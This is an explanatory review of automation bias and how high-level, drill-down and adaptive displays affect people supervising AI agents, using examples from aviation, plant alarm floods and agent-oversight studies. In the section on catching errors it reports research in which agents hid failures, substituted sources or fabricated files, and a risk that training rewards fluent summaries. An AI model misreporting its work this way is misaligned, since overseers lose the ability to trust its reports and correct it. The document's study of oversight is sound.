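# Automation bias and information displays for human supervisors of AI systems: high-level, drill-down and adaptive interfaces compared

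## Automation bias, overload and the three kinds of display

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots and flight computers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of this tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act.

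A human supervisor watches over an automated system, judges its output, and may correct or stop it. Supervisors know the system mostly through a screen. What the screen shows affects how much they must take in, how readily they accept wrong advice, and whether they can intervene in time to help. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) list the interface as one cause of automation bias, even for users as highly trained as airline pilots.

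Designers choose among three broad kinds of display. A high-level display shows filtered, aggregated or summarised information. A drill-down display lets the supervisor open the data beneath a summary or recommendation. In an adaptive display, software changes what appears according to the situation or the supervisor's own state, for instance how busy they are. (Where only the supervisor can make the change, the display is adaptable.)

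### One refund on three screens

In a hypothetical mail-order firm, one employee supervises six AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. The agents pay refunds, cancel subscriptions and change delivery addresses on live customer accounts. Software for supervising agents already exists. *AgentGUI* (2026), for example, presents an open-source interface for observing and steering fleets of long-running agents. The supervisor has the controls that *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists among the most practical: she can preview a plan, confirm a step before it happens, and pause an agent or take over from it. She has to judge the agents' actions while they are running because, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors, and some actions are costly or irreversible.

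At 10:42 one agent is ready to refund 480 euros for a returned lamp. The firm gave this customer store credit for the same lamp yesterday. The agent checked the card payments, found no earlier refund, and never opened the store-credit page.

On a high-level display the supervisor sees six rows, five of them green. The sixth reads "refund, 480 euros, within policy, recommended action: approve". She can take in the state of all six agents in a few seconds, but nothing on the screen shows the store credit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the low-level details of a step. A row that includes a recommended action belongs to a command display. A status display would give only the state of affairs, such as "lamp received, no card refund paid". Either kind of row can appear on any of the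 three designs.

A drill-down display has the same six rows, each with an arrow that opens the agent's steps, its reasons and the customer's account, including yesterday's credit. A supervisor who opens the account will probably see the duplicate. But she needs a reason to open this row rather than the other five, and a minute or two to read it.

Suppose finally that the software has a rule that flags two payments to one customer within two days. An adaptive display then enlarges the sixth row, opens the account at yesterday's entry and shrinks the other agents to a line each. The duplicate is now hard to miss, but only because the designers wrote a rule that covers it. If they had thought only of refunds above 1,000 euros, the lamp refund would have stayed in an ordinary row. Enlarging that row also leaves less room to show problems with other agents.

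### Bias, complacency and overload

The supervisor makes a commission error if she acts on wrong automated advice, for example by approving the refund because the row recommends it, without looking at the account. She makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, she might not notice that another agent has changed a delivery address to a stranger's, because its row stayed green and she did not look.

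Both have happened outside the laboratory. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues recount that the driver was watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. They also cite the British Post Office, where people kept accepting the output of a faulty non-AI accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted as a result.

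Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Because it is a habit, a supervisor can be complacent for weeks without making an error if the agents happen to be right. Over-reliance is the observable result of automation bias or complacency, when the supervisor accepts wrong output. Many writers use these words more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as over-relying on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information, which combines the tendency with its result. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that definitions of over-reliance across several disciplines agree on some points, including that it is typically unintentional and stems from misplaced trust or expectations.

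The distinction between tendency and result matters because a person can accept wrong output without any bias. Suppose the supervisor also handles refunds of ten euros. The agent gets one in a thousand of these wrong, and a check costs about a euro of her working time, so checking every one would spend a euro to save an average of one cent. Instead, she checks one in fifty to see whether the error rate has changed and lets the rest through. If one of those turns out to be wrong, it counts as an accepted error, but she was still right not to check it. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* the loss that the check would prevent and *c* the cost of checking. If the agent gets one large refund in fifty wrong, checking the lamp refund saves 9.60 euros on average for the same euro of time, and a supervisor who habitually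 skips such checks is complacent.

A supervisor is overloaded when more information or decisions reach her than she can handle in the time available. If all six agents ask for approval within one minute and each check takes two, she will approve some requests unread however conscientious she is. To an observer this looks the same as automation bias, but the remedy is different. An overloaded supervisor needs fewer requests or fewer agents to oversee, while a biased one might need better evidence. The amount of review a system needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

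Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the lamp example, the supervisor needs to know that a refund is pending, that the firm has already compensated this customer, and that approval will send out money that may be hard to get back. Supervisors can lose situation awareness when they are overloaded, but also when they stop following events during a quiet afternoon because the software is handling everything.

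### The experiments of the 1990s

The foundational evidence for automation bias comes from flight simulations. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft (airliners with computer screens for instruments) fly scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. The paper describes the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

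The clearest numbers come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates at a simplified flight display, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this line of work. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that displayed a message at each event with the action to take. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

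No message appeared for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the message contradicted the gauges or the map. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one never did. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds.

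The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. It had about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. These totals weight every event equally. If an aid tends to fail on the rare and dangerous events, a supervisor using it could make fewer errors overall and still allow more damage.

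Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" beside every message and instructing students that they must verify each one made no difference. Only training that explained the two kinds of error helped. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong messages, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this training had no effect on omission errors.

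People who follow a computer's message when a gauge on the same screen contradicts it may not have looked at the gauge, or they may have looked and believed the message anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency in which the computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges pointed to the other. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. Across 18 versions, the students mostly sided with the more reliable source. Some leaned toward the computer and others toward the gauges, but on average they showed no preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, produced the same average result. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from not looking at the gauges.

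If she is right, a display that puts the contradicting figure beside the recommendation should prevent many commission errors, and one that leaves it a click away should prevent fewer. A weakness of this inference is that it relies on people reading a scenario. Someone operating a joystick after an hour of correct messages might see a gauge and still disregard it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two engineering psychologists, joined this research to a separate literature on complacency in a 2010 review in the journal *Human Factors*. Their integrated model centres on attention. How inclined a person is to attend to the automated task depends on their disposition and experience, and on how reliable and consistent the system is and how much of the work it does. Other work competes for the same attention. When attention falls, the person samples the raw information less often, or looks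 at it without taking it in, and loses situation awareness. If the automation is right, nothing bad happens, which encourages the person to check even less next time. If it is wrong, the person makes an omission or commission error, and pays more attention afterwards if they notice the failure.

The model explains why complacency can build unnoticed for a long time, and why it affects experts as well as novices. People can also look at information without taking it in, which allows for errors that Skitka's explanation does not cover. The role of competing tasks is less settled. Complacency occurs mainly when people have several things to do at once, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that researchers have also observed automation bias in people with a single task. It adds that the difficulty of verifying the output may itself be a cause.

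The students in Skitka's study had four gauges that were always visible and always correct. An AI agent's supervisor may instead have several screens of text, and the deciding fact may be on a page the agent never opened.

### What a drill-down can open

The detail beneath an agent's summary can be evidence about the world, a stated reason or a record of actions, and a supervisor can use each differently. The customer's account is evidence about the world, because it would read the same whatever the agent had written. For work on live websites, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists the state of the account, receipts and independent queries as typical evidence of success. A sentence such as "I searched for earlier refunds and found none" is a stated reason. It comes from the same source as the recommendation, and a language model's explanation need not match the process that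 produced its answer. A line such as "10:41, opened card payments" is part of the record of actions. In the lamp case, this record helps only a supervisor who notices that no line mentions store credit.

In practice, interfaces combine the three kinds of display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. One side of the screen shows the agent's plan, a text description of each action and summaries of groups of actions. The other side shows a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. Together these form what designers call a trace, the record of an agent's steps, its stated reasons and the results of its actions.

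Twelve employees of a large technology firm used it, and one of them had the agent order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. So a record of actions is more useful when the surrounding software logs it than when the agent writes it. Even then, the record shows that a step took place but may not show that it worked.

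Verification, strictly defined, means checking an automated output against other information before accepting it. Designers call a display transparent when it shows the automation's goals, reasons, confidence or predictions. Reading the agent's reasons can expose a gap in them, but designers can add a lot of transparency without giving the supervisor any other information to check the output against.

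### How researchers measure supervision

The most direct measure of automation bias is how often people accept wrong advice. Studies also need to measure how often people reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance, because a display that merely made supervisors suspicious would lower the first rate but raise the second.

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a supervisor stops, and *F* the share of right outputs that she stops by mistake. The function *z* turns each share into a position on a normal curve. Then:

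- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones;
- response bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], is how much it takes before she objects at all.

Two hypothetical supervisors each review the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The first stops 84% of the wrong outputs and 16% of the right ones, so she catches about 17 errors and holds up about 157 good outputs. The second stops 50% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones, so he catches 10 errors and holds up about 20 good outputs. Their sensitivity is nearly the same (*d′* is about 2 for both), but their response bias differs, at 0 for her and about 1 for him. Better evidence on the screen could raise his sensitivity, whereas a warning about automation bias might only make him stop more outputs, good and bad alike. His reluctance to stop outputs also need not be automation bias, since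 it may be the right policy where errors do little harm and delays do a lot.

Neither number shows how a supervisor reached a decision, so researchers also record the verification rate, the share of outputs for which people consulted other information before accepting. They usually take it from logs, which show what people opened but not whether they read it. Asking people is a worse way to measure verification. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that the twelve users in its study could describe reduced oversight but might not recognise it as it happened.

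Researchers mostly measure workload by self-report, using questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index, which covers factors including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. These ratings don't necessarily match performance. Students in Skitka's study found the task equally difficult with and without the aid, although their performance scores differed.

The last two measures are the time from the start of a problem until the supervisor detects it and the time from detection until she has intervened effectively. Speed can also improve while accuracy does not. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a redesigned trace, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right.

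Agreement with the automation is the easiest thing to count, but it cannot by itself show bias, because the advice is usually right. Even agreement with wrong advice proves little, since the person might have made the same mistake without it. Suppose supervisors accept 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, and similar people who see no recommendation make the same mistake in 25 of those 100 cases. The advice then accounts for five of the 30 errors, and the difficulty of the cases accounts for the other 25.

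One way around this is to have people decide before they see the advice, then count how often they switch from a correct decision to a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* takes this measure from an earlier review, which called such switches "negative consultations". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the first decision already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether people relied on it.

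The method suits a pathologist looking at a slide but works poorly for the supervisor of six agents. She never makes a first decision about the lamp, and asking her for one would give her back the work that the firm handed to the agent. An unaided comparison group like Skitka's avoids that problem, but people who do a forty-step task by hand are no longer doing the supervisor's job. Research on oversight has mostly stayed with tasks that are easier to control. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory qualitative study of developers who use software agents, describes the field's controlled studies as mostly artificial verification tasks with proxy measures, and research on how people oversee AI systems in real work as only beginning.

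## The case for filtered, high-level displays

Operators of power stations and chemical plants had too much on their screens decades before anyone supervised an AI agent. The engineers who manage alarms at these plants, designers of overview screens, and builders of consoles for fleets of drones or agents all want supervisors to see less, because attention is limited. If a screen shows more than a person can read in the time available, that person has to choose in a hurry what to ignore. Engineers can make that choice months earlier, when they have time to work out which signals matter.

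### Alarm floods

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost coolant until part of its core melted. The President's Commission on the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. A shift supervisor told the Commission that, even on ordinary days, the number of lit alarms in the control room had never fallen below 52.

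The operators still filtered the information, but badly. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, recounts that the operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some readings that did not fit. Fewer alarms might not have saved the reactor, because no instrument showed the coolant level in the core and nothing on the panel showed that the valve was stuck. But a filter could have given the operators more time to think about the readings they did have.

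Alarms came faster at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counted 275 in roughly the last eleven minutes before an explosion there in July 1994, about one every two and a half seconds. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, operators responded less effectively because there were too many alarms, and their screens gave no overview of the process. The control system showed one control valve as open when it was shut. An overview with the flows into and out of each vessel side by side might have exposed the mismatch. But HSE also lists poor maintenance, unassessed changes to the plant and attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been off as contributing factors, so we can't tell from this accident how much a better display would have helped.

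Alarms had multiplied partly because they became easier to add. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) describes the control panels used until the 1970s, which showed operators everything at once and let them diagnose a fault from the pattern. Each alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add an alarm with a click, while the operator sees only one part of the process at a time, through a "moving window".

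Process plants now have targets for alarm rates. The main sources are ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide published by an association of industrial equipment users and now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE draws on both to define an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Emerson, a maker of control systems, publishes a table of targets based largely on the EEMUA guide. One operator should receive an average of one or two alarms every ten minutes and never more than ten, and the system should be in flood less than 1% of the time. According to the table, action is needed if the average exceeds three or floods take up more than 5% of the time.

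By that measure, the operators at Three Mile Island received at least ten times the maximum, and those at Milford Haven about 25 times. But a limit on the alarm rate is a crude safeguard, because a blocked filter and an overheating reactor each count as one alarm, and a plant could meet the limit by deleting alarms that operators need.

### From thirty alarms to three

Alarm engineers begin by asking what each alarm is for. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be useful and relevant, and should have a defined response that the operator has enough time to carry out. A message that requires no action may belong in a log, but it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

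The remaining alarms can still flood the screen when one fault sets off many of them. Suppose that a cooling pump stops in a hypothetical chemical plant and the operator gets 30 alarms in two minutes. One reports the stopped pump. Eight report low flow or low pressure in the four pipes it feeds, and six report rising temperatures in the vessels those pipes cool. A level sensor hovering around its limit has sounded twelve times, and three alarms come from a tank under maintenance. EEMUA covers methods for dealing with each kind:

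- A deadband stops the level sensor from repeating itself. Once its alarm has sounded, the reading must move well clear of the limit before it can sound again, so twelve alarms become one and 19 remain.
- Shelving lets the operator set aside the three alarms from the tank under maintenance for a while, which leaves 16.
- Logical suppression uses a rule about causes. When the pump has stopped, low flow and low pressure in its pipes are expected, so the software holds back those eight alarms, and eight remain.
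- Grouping replaces the six temperature alarms with a single line, "cooling lost, six vessels". The operator now has three lines to read.
- Prioritisation puts them in order by the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. If one vessel will overheat in four minutes, the cooling line goes to the top, the pump comes next and the level sensor last.

The operator can now see what has happened and what to do about it, which thirty separate lines would have obscured. But this depends on the rules. If one of the four pipes had also burst, the suppression rule would have hidden the low-pressure alarm that indicated the burst. The EEMUA guide therefore also covers who may authorise suppression, how to display suppressed and shelved alarms, and the full alarm list. Filtering in this tradition changes what the operator sees first while keeping the other alarms accessible.

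The same methods would suit the mail-order firm. If its payment provider went down and all six agents retried a refund once a minute, the supervisor would get 60 error messages in ten minutes. She needs only one message that states how many refunds the outage affects.

### Combining many readings into one picture

Software can also do some of the operator's mental arithmetic. To tell whether two aircraft will come too close, an air traffic controller has to project both paths forward and compare when each aircraft reaches the crossing point. A solution space diagram does this for every speed and heading one of the aircraft could take. It marks the combinations that would lead to a conflict as a red triangle and draws that aircraft's present speed and heading as a line. If the tip of the line lies inside the triangle, the two aircraft are in conflict.

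Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visual Feedback*, tested the diagram on 24 engineering students in groups of 13 and 11. Each student looked at still radar pictures of two aircraft, for ten seconds each, and pressed a key if they expected a collision. In the 36 pictures the researchers analysed, one group had the diagram and the other had only the aircraft symbols with lines showing their speed.

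Students with the diagram detected 93.4% of the conflicts, compared with 79.1% for those without it. They took 2.5 seconds instead of 4.6 and rated the task easier, at 1.5 against 4.6 on a ten-point scale. False-alarm rates did not differ significantly, at 14.6% with the diagram and 17.5% without. These group averages give a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 2.6 with the diagram and 1.7 without, so the students with the diagram were not just pressing the key more readily.

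The diagram also changed where the students looked. They spent 57% of their time on the aircraft that carried it, up from 29%, and 13% on the other aircraft, down from 25%. This did no harm because the diagram was always right. If a faulty sensor had put the triangle in the wrong place, the students would have spent less time on the symbols that could have revealed the error. Some also misread a correct diagram. In six pictures the line crossed the triangle but its tip lay safely beyond, and roughly a quarter to a third of the students reported a conflict that wasn't there.

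A simpler kind of processing shows the readings unchanged but highlights the abnormal ones. In *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, Kaber asked 48 people who had never supervised drones to monitor a simulated surveillance flight, each using one of three consoles. The standard version listed system readings beside their normal ranges. The enhanced version also showed an icon whenever a reading left its range and used colours and symbols to mark each alarm's priority. The degraded version showed the readings without ranges or priorities, so participants had to remember these or look them up.

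With the enhanced console, people took 7.8 seconds to rank the alarms by priority, compared with 11.3 on the standard console and 17.5 on the degraded one. They noticed abnormal readings in 4.1 seconds instead of nearly ten. Their workload scores were lower (37, against 44 and 49). They also correctly answered more questions about the state of the flight, so in this experiment processing the information for people did not reduce their situation awareness.

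The three consoles differed in many other ways, including their maps and menus, so the workload scores don't isolate the effect of highlighting. Participants also supervised only one drone. The results suggest that highlighting helps novices who would otherwise have to search through plain numbers. The enhanced console kept those numbers on the screen, so the results don't support removing them.

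Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary tests in which experienced military personnel matched missiles to missions. One display listed missile capabilities and mission requirements in detail. The other showed the information in a graphic and used a search algorithm to narrow the options. The users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but they felt that the graphic left out details they needed to understand the problem fully.

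Layered screens can address both complaints. The operator starts from an overview of the whole plant that shows perhaps a dozen vital measures, each drawn against its normal range so that deviations stand out. Selecting a unit opens its controls, and further screens show single pieces of equipment and their histories. The overview partly restores the old panels' view of everything at once, without their hundreds of separate lamps. It has to stay visible while the operator works in the lower layers; otherwise the operator again sees only one part of the plant at a time.

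### Reporting by exception

AI agents produce long accounts of routine work even when nothing is wrong, a problem for their supervisors that plant operators mostly don't have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the details of agents' work as dense, lengthy, quickly generated and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Under reporting by exception, the display alerts the supervisor only when an agent crosses a set bound.

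Filtering can save a supervisor a lot of time. If each of the mail-order firm's six agents takes 30 actions an hour and a check takes two minutes, checking all 180 actions would take six hours of work every hour. If the bounds catch one action in twenty, the supervisor has nine to check, which takes 18 minutes. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the transfer of selected decisions to a person as a basic mechanism for supervising fleets of agents, because one supervisor cannot review every decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful, until they approve by reflex. If so, a supervisor who sees nine requests may stop more errors than one who sees 180.

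People seem to prefer not having to monitor an agent constantly. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) discusses agents that carry out tasks in a browser alongside their user. Users were more satisfied when the agent intervened only as needed than when they had to monitor it continuously. With an earlier version of the agent, people spent under half a minute intervening, yet on average they were unsure whether the agent had saved them time. The paper identifies the inability to ask for help unprompted as a key limitation of current agents. However, satisfaction is weak evidence about safety, since people may enjoy not having to monitor an agent even when they should.

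The bounds need to be set as carefully as any alarm. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of customer-service agents at OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, which can adjust the thresholds for calling in a person when staffing is tight. This keeps the queue short, but wrong refunds still cost just as much, and a supervisor who sees fewer exceptions may think the agents are making fewer mistakes.

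Reporting by exception is also easy to confuse with management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it. The American Patriot missile system has both an automatic mode of this kind and a mode in which an operator must approve each launch. Cummings and colleagues report that crews usually left it in automatic mode, where they had about 15 seconds to veto a launch. That was too little time to rule out the false targets the radar was known to produce or to establish whether an aircraft was friendly. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April. A system that reports only exceptions can instead hold the unusual action until the supervisor decides, though this causes a delay.

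### How many agents one person can supervise

Supervisors can perform worse when they have more vehicles to control. In a 2004 simulation study summarised by Cummings and colleagues, people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight by giving high-level instructions rather than steering them. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every four minutes or every two. Cummings and colleagues also note that studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

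Workload can rise with as few as two agents. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, had 12 undergraduates work with an assistant that recommended unmanned vehicles for search missions and a system that kept a ship on its path. The students monitored either one agent at a time or two at once, with the same total number of tasks. Average workload rose from 39.8 to 48.3 with two at once, and self-rated situation awareness fell from 25.0 to 16.6. Awareness fell further with two agents of different kinds than with two of the same kind.

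The amount of work had not changed, so the extra load came from dividing attention. The experiment was small, though, and its reported results don't show whether the students made more mistakes with two agents. Self-ratings of awareness are also a doubtful measure, and Cummings and colleagues say they reflect people's judgment more than their awareness. Neither experiment establishes a general limit on how many systems one person can supervise, because sixteen missiles that mostly run on their own can be easier to supervise than two agents that constantly need decisions.

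Researchers in robotics express this with a formula called fan-out:

agents per supervisor = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with an agent, and waiting time is how long the agent is idle before she gets to it. Suppose that each agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs her for one. She can deal with ten other agents during those 10 minutes, so she can supervise 11 in total. If each agent also waits one minute for her, the estimate falls to 10 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 6. She could spend that minute helping another agent, so the lower estimate reflects the agents' idle time more than a limit on her working time.

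In terms of the formula, a high-level display might help in two ways. A summary that lets the supervisor grasp a case quickly shortens the interaction time, and reporting by exception means she doesn't have to check on agents during the neglect time. But the number of agents she can supervise also depends on how long they can run without her. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If ten steps take two minutes and the intervention takes one, a supervisor can manage three agents, whatever display she uses.

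In practice, agents' requests can overlap, so the waiting time depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to predict. A standard queueing model with one supervisor lets neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 10 minutes and one minute. In that model, each of 11 agents would wait about two minutes per request, although the answer of 11 was calculated with no waiting time. Even with six agents, the average wait would be about 40 seconds.

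Agents can, however, make use of the time they spend waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that compete for one person's attention and can keep working after asking a question. If an agent finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question, which frees the person to help the others. Whether it should search again or ask depends on how many searches have failed, how available the person is and what the other agents need. A screen that lists requests only in order of arrival does not take advantage of these gains.

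The formula also treats all agents as alike and has no term for the effort of switching between them, which mattered in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. More seriously, it leaves out the quality of supervision. If the supervisor cuts interaction time to six seconds by approving each request unread, fan-out rises from 11 to 101. A firm that judged its displays by the number of agents per person would be rewarding complacency. It would also need to measure how many wrong actions supervisors stop and how well agent summaries help reviewers find errors.

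At the largest scale, a human supervisor cannot read everything that AI agents send each other. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each sends 60 messages a day, one person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 167 hours, more than four working weeks, to look through a single day's traffic. Software would have to select and summarise the messages before a supervisor could follow them.

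## The case for access to the underlying data

If the software that summarises messages between 1,000 agents misses an error, a supervisor who reads only the summary will miss it too. Engineers who design control rooms raised the same concern long before AI agents existed. They argued that a supervisor who sees only a machine's conclusion can stop the machine but can't correct it, because she has no way of knowing when it is wrong.

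### What it takes to catch an error

The argument for access is that, to catch an error, the supervisor needs information that the AI lacked or misread. A summary made from the AI's own output does not contain this information, so she needs access to independent evidence.

Sometimes she already knows the information in the first step. If an agent proposed to refund 4,800 euros for a desk lamp, she would object without opening anything, because she knows roughly what lamps cost. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes how people use contextual cues and their own uncertainty to infer when an algorithm is likely to be wrong. But a one-line summary leaves out most of the context, and the 480-euro refund looked ordinary.

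The second step is almost a matter of logic. Suppose two customers each return a 480-euro lamp, and only one of them received store credit yesterday. An agent that never opens the store-credit page writes the same row for both, so the supervisor can't distinguish them from the row, however carefully she reads it. Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, a summary that depends on the world only through the agent's output can't carry more information about the world than that output did. A clearer layout might help her spot two contradictory claims, but it can't show her the store credit that the agent never looked up.

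This applies to summaries of an AI's output, not to short displays in general. If the firm's own software took the figure from the customer's account and added "already compensated: 480 euros" to the row, she could catch the duplicate without opening anything. The difference is where the information comes from. At Three Mile Island, the light for the stuck relief valve went out because it responded to the order to close the valve, not to the valve's position.

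In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi draw on earlier work by Passi to argue that developers build agents to "surface their own processing on their own terms". They write that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They cite research in which agents concealed failures by presenting unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones or fabricating files. A summary built from such an agent's report would repeat its false claims, so they recommend that auditors check summaries against raw action logs.

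Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train a system. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads fluently, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries even when the actions behind them are wrong. Mitchell and her co-authors present this as a risk and did not measure it, but it is still a reason to give supervisors some evidence that the agent's training does not shape, such as the customer's account.

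The third step does not justify showing the supervisor everything. If the firm knew in advance to compare every refund with the account's history, a second program could do that more cheaply than a person. Access matters most for errors nobody anticipated, where the supervisor has to improvise a check.

### How much a second judgement adds

Signal detection theory makes the argument exact. The supervisor and the agent both judge whether the firm owes a refund, and each has a sensitivity, *h* for the human and *a* for the AI. Their impressions are noisy, because a bad refund sometimes looks fine and a good one sometimes looks suspicious. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) explains that adding two impressions partly cancels this noise if the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other.

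Often it isn't. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled operators and automatic alarms in factories, cockpits and control rooms as watching noisy channels that were partially correlated. Let *r* be that correlation, which is 0 when the two sets of errors are unrelated. If the noise follows a normal curve and someone weights the two impressions ideally, then:

best joint sensitivity = √[(*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*) / (1 − *r*²)]

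In this example, the supervisor has *h* = 1.5 and the agent has *a* = 2. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 cases, half of them bad, and no bias towards either answer.

| Who decides | Joint sensitivity | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 2.0 | 159 |
| Both, *r* = 0 | 2.5 | 106 |
| Both, *r* = 0.5 | 2.08 | 149 |
| Both, *r* = 0.75 | 2.0 | 159 |

With independent errors, a supervisor who is worse than the agent still removes a third of its mistakes. At a correlation of 0.75 she adds nothing. The ideal weight on her impression is proportional to *h* − *ra*, which reaches zero when *r* = *h*/*a*. (Above that point the formula gives a rising sensitivity again, but only because an ideal calculator could use her impression to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. A real supervisor is unlikely to manage that.)

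A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary is at that zero point. Suppose her impression is the agent's plus some random error of her own, from haste or misreading. More error lowers her sensitivity and the correlation in the same proportion, so *r* always equals *h*/*a*. Even if she is attentive and fairly accurate, she does not improve on the agent.

Opening the underlying data can lower *r* and raise the supervisor's sensitivity, *h*. Lowering *r* to 0.5 without raising *h* prevents only ten errors in 1,000, so evidence that shares half its faults with the agent's helps little. If the data also raise *h* to 2, errors fall to about 124 in 1,000.

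The formula also assumes that she knows how strongly the agent's evidence supports each answer. If she gets only a yes or no, the best she can do is demand more evidence before contradicting the agent than before agreeing with it. The joint sensitivity in the independent case then falls from 2.5 to about 2.3, calculated by the method in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*.

These figures are upper limits, and people usually fall short of them. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people whether pictures of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Participants' performance came closest to the two least efficient of seven strategies for combining their own judgement with the aid's. They did about as well when the aid gave only a verdict as when it also showed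 how strong its evidence was, so people may not achieve the gain from 2.3 to 2.5 in practice.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They argue that once the errors of the two are sufficiently correlated, no rule for weighing their answers by confidence can outperform the better of the two. Their result does not cover interaction that produces new answers. A supervisor who opens an account and finds a forgotten credit arguably produces a new answer, because she adds a fact that neither she nor the agent had.

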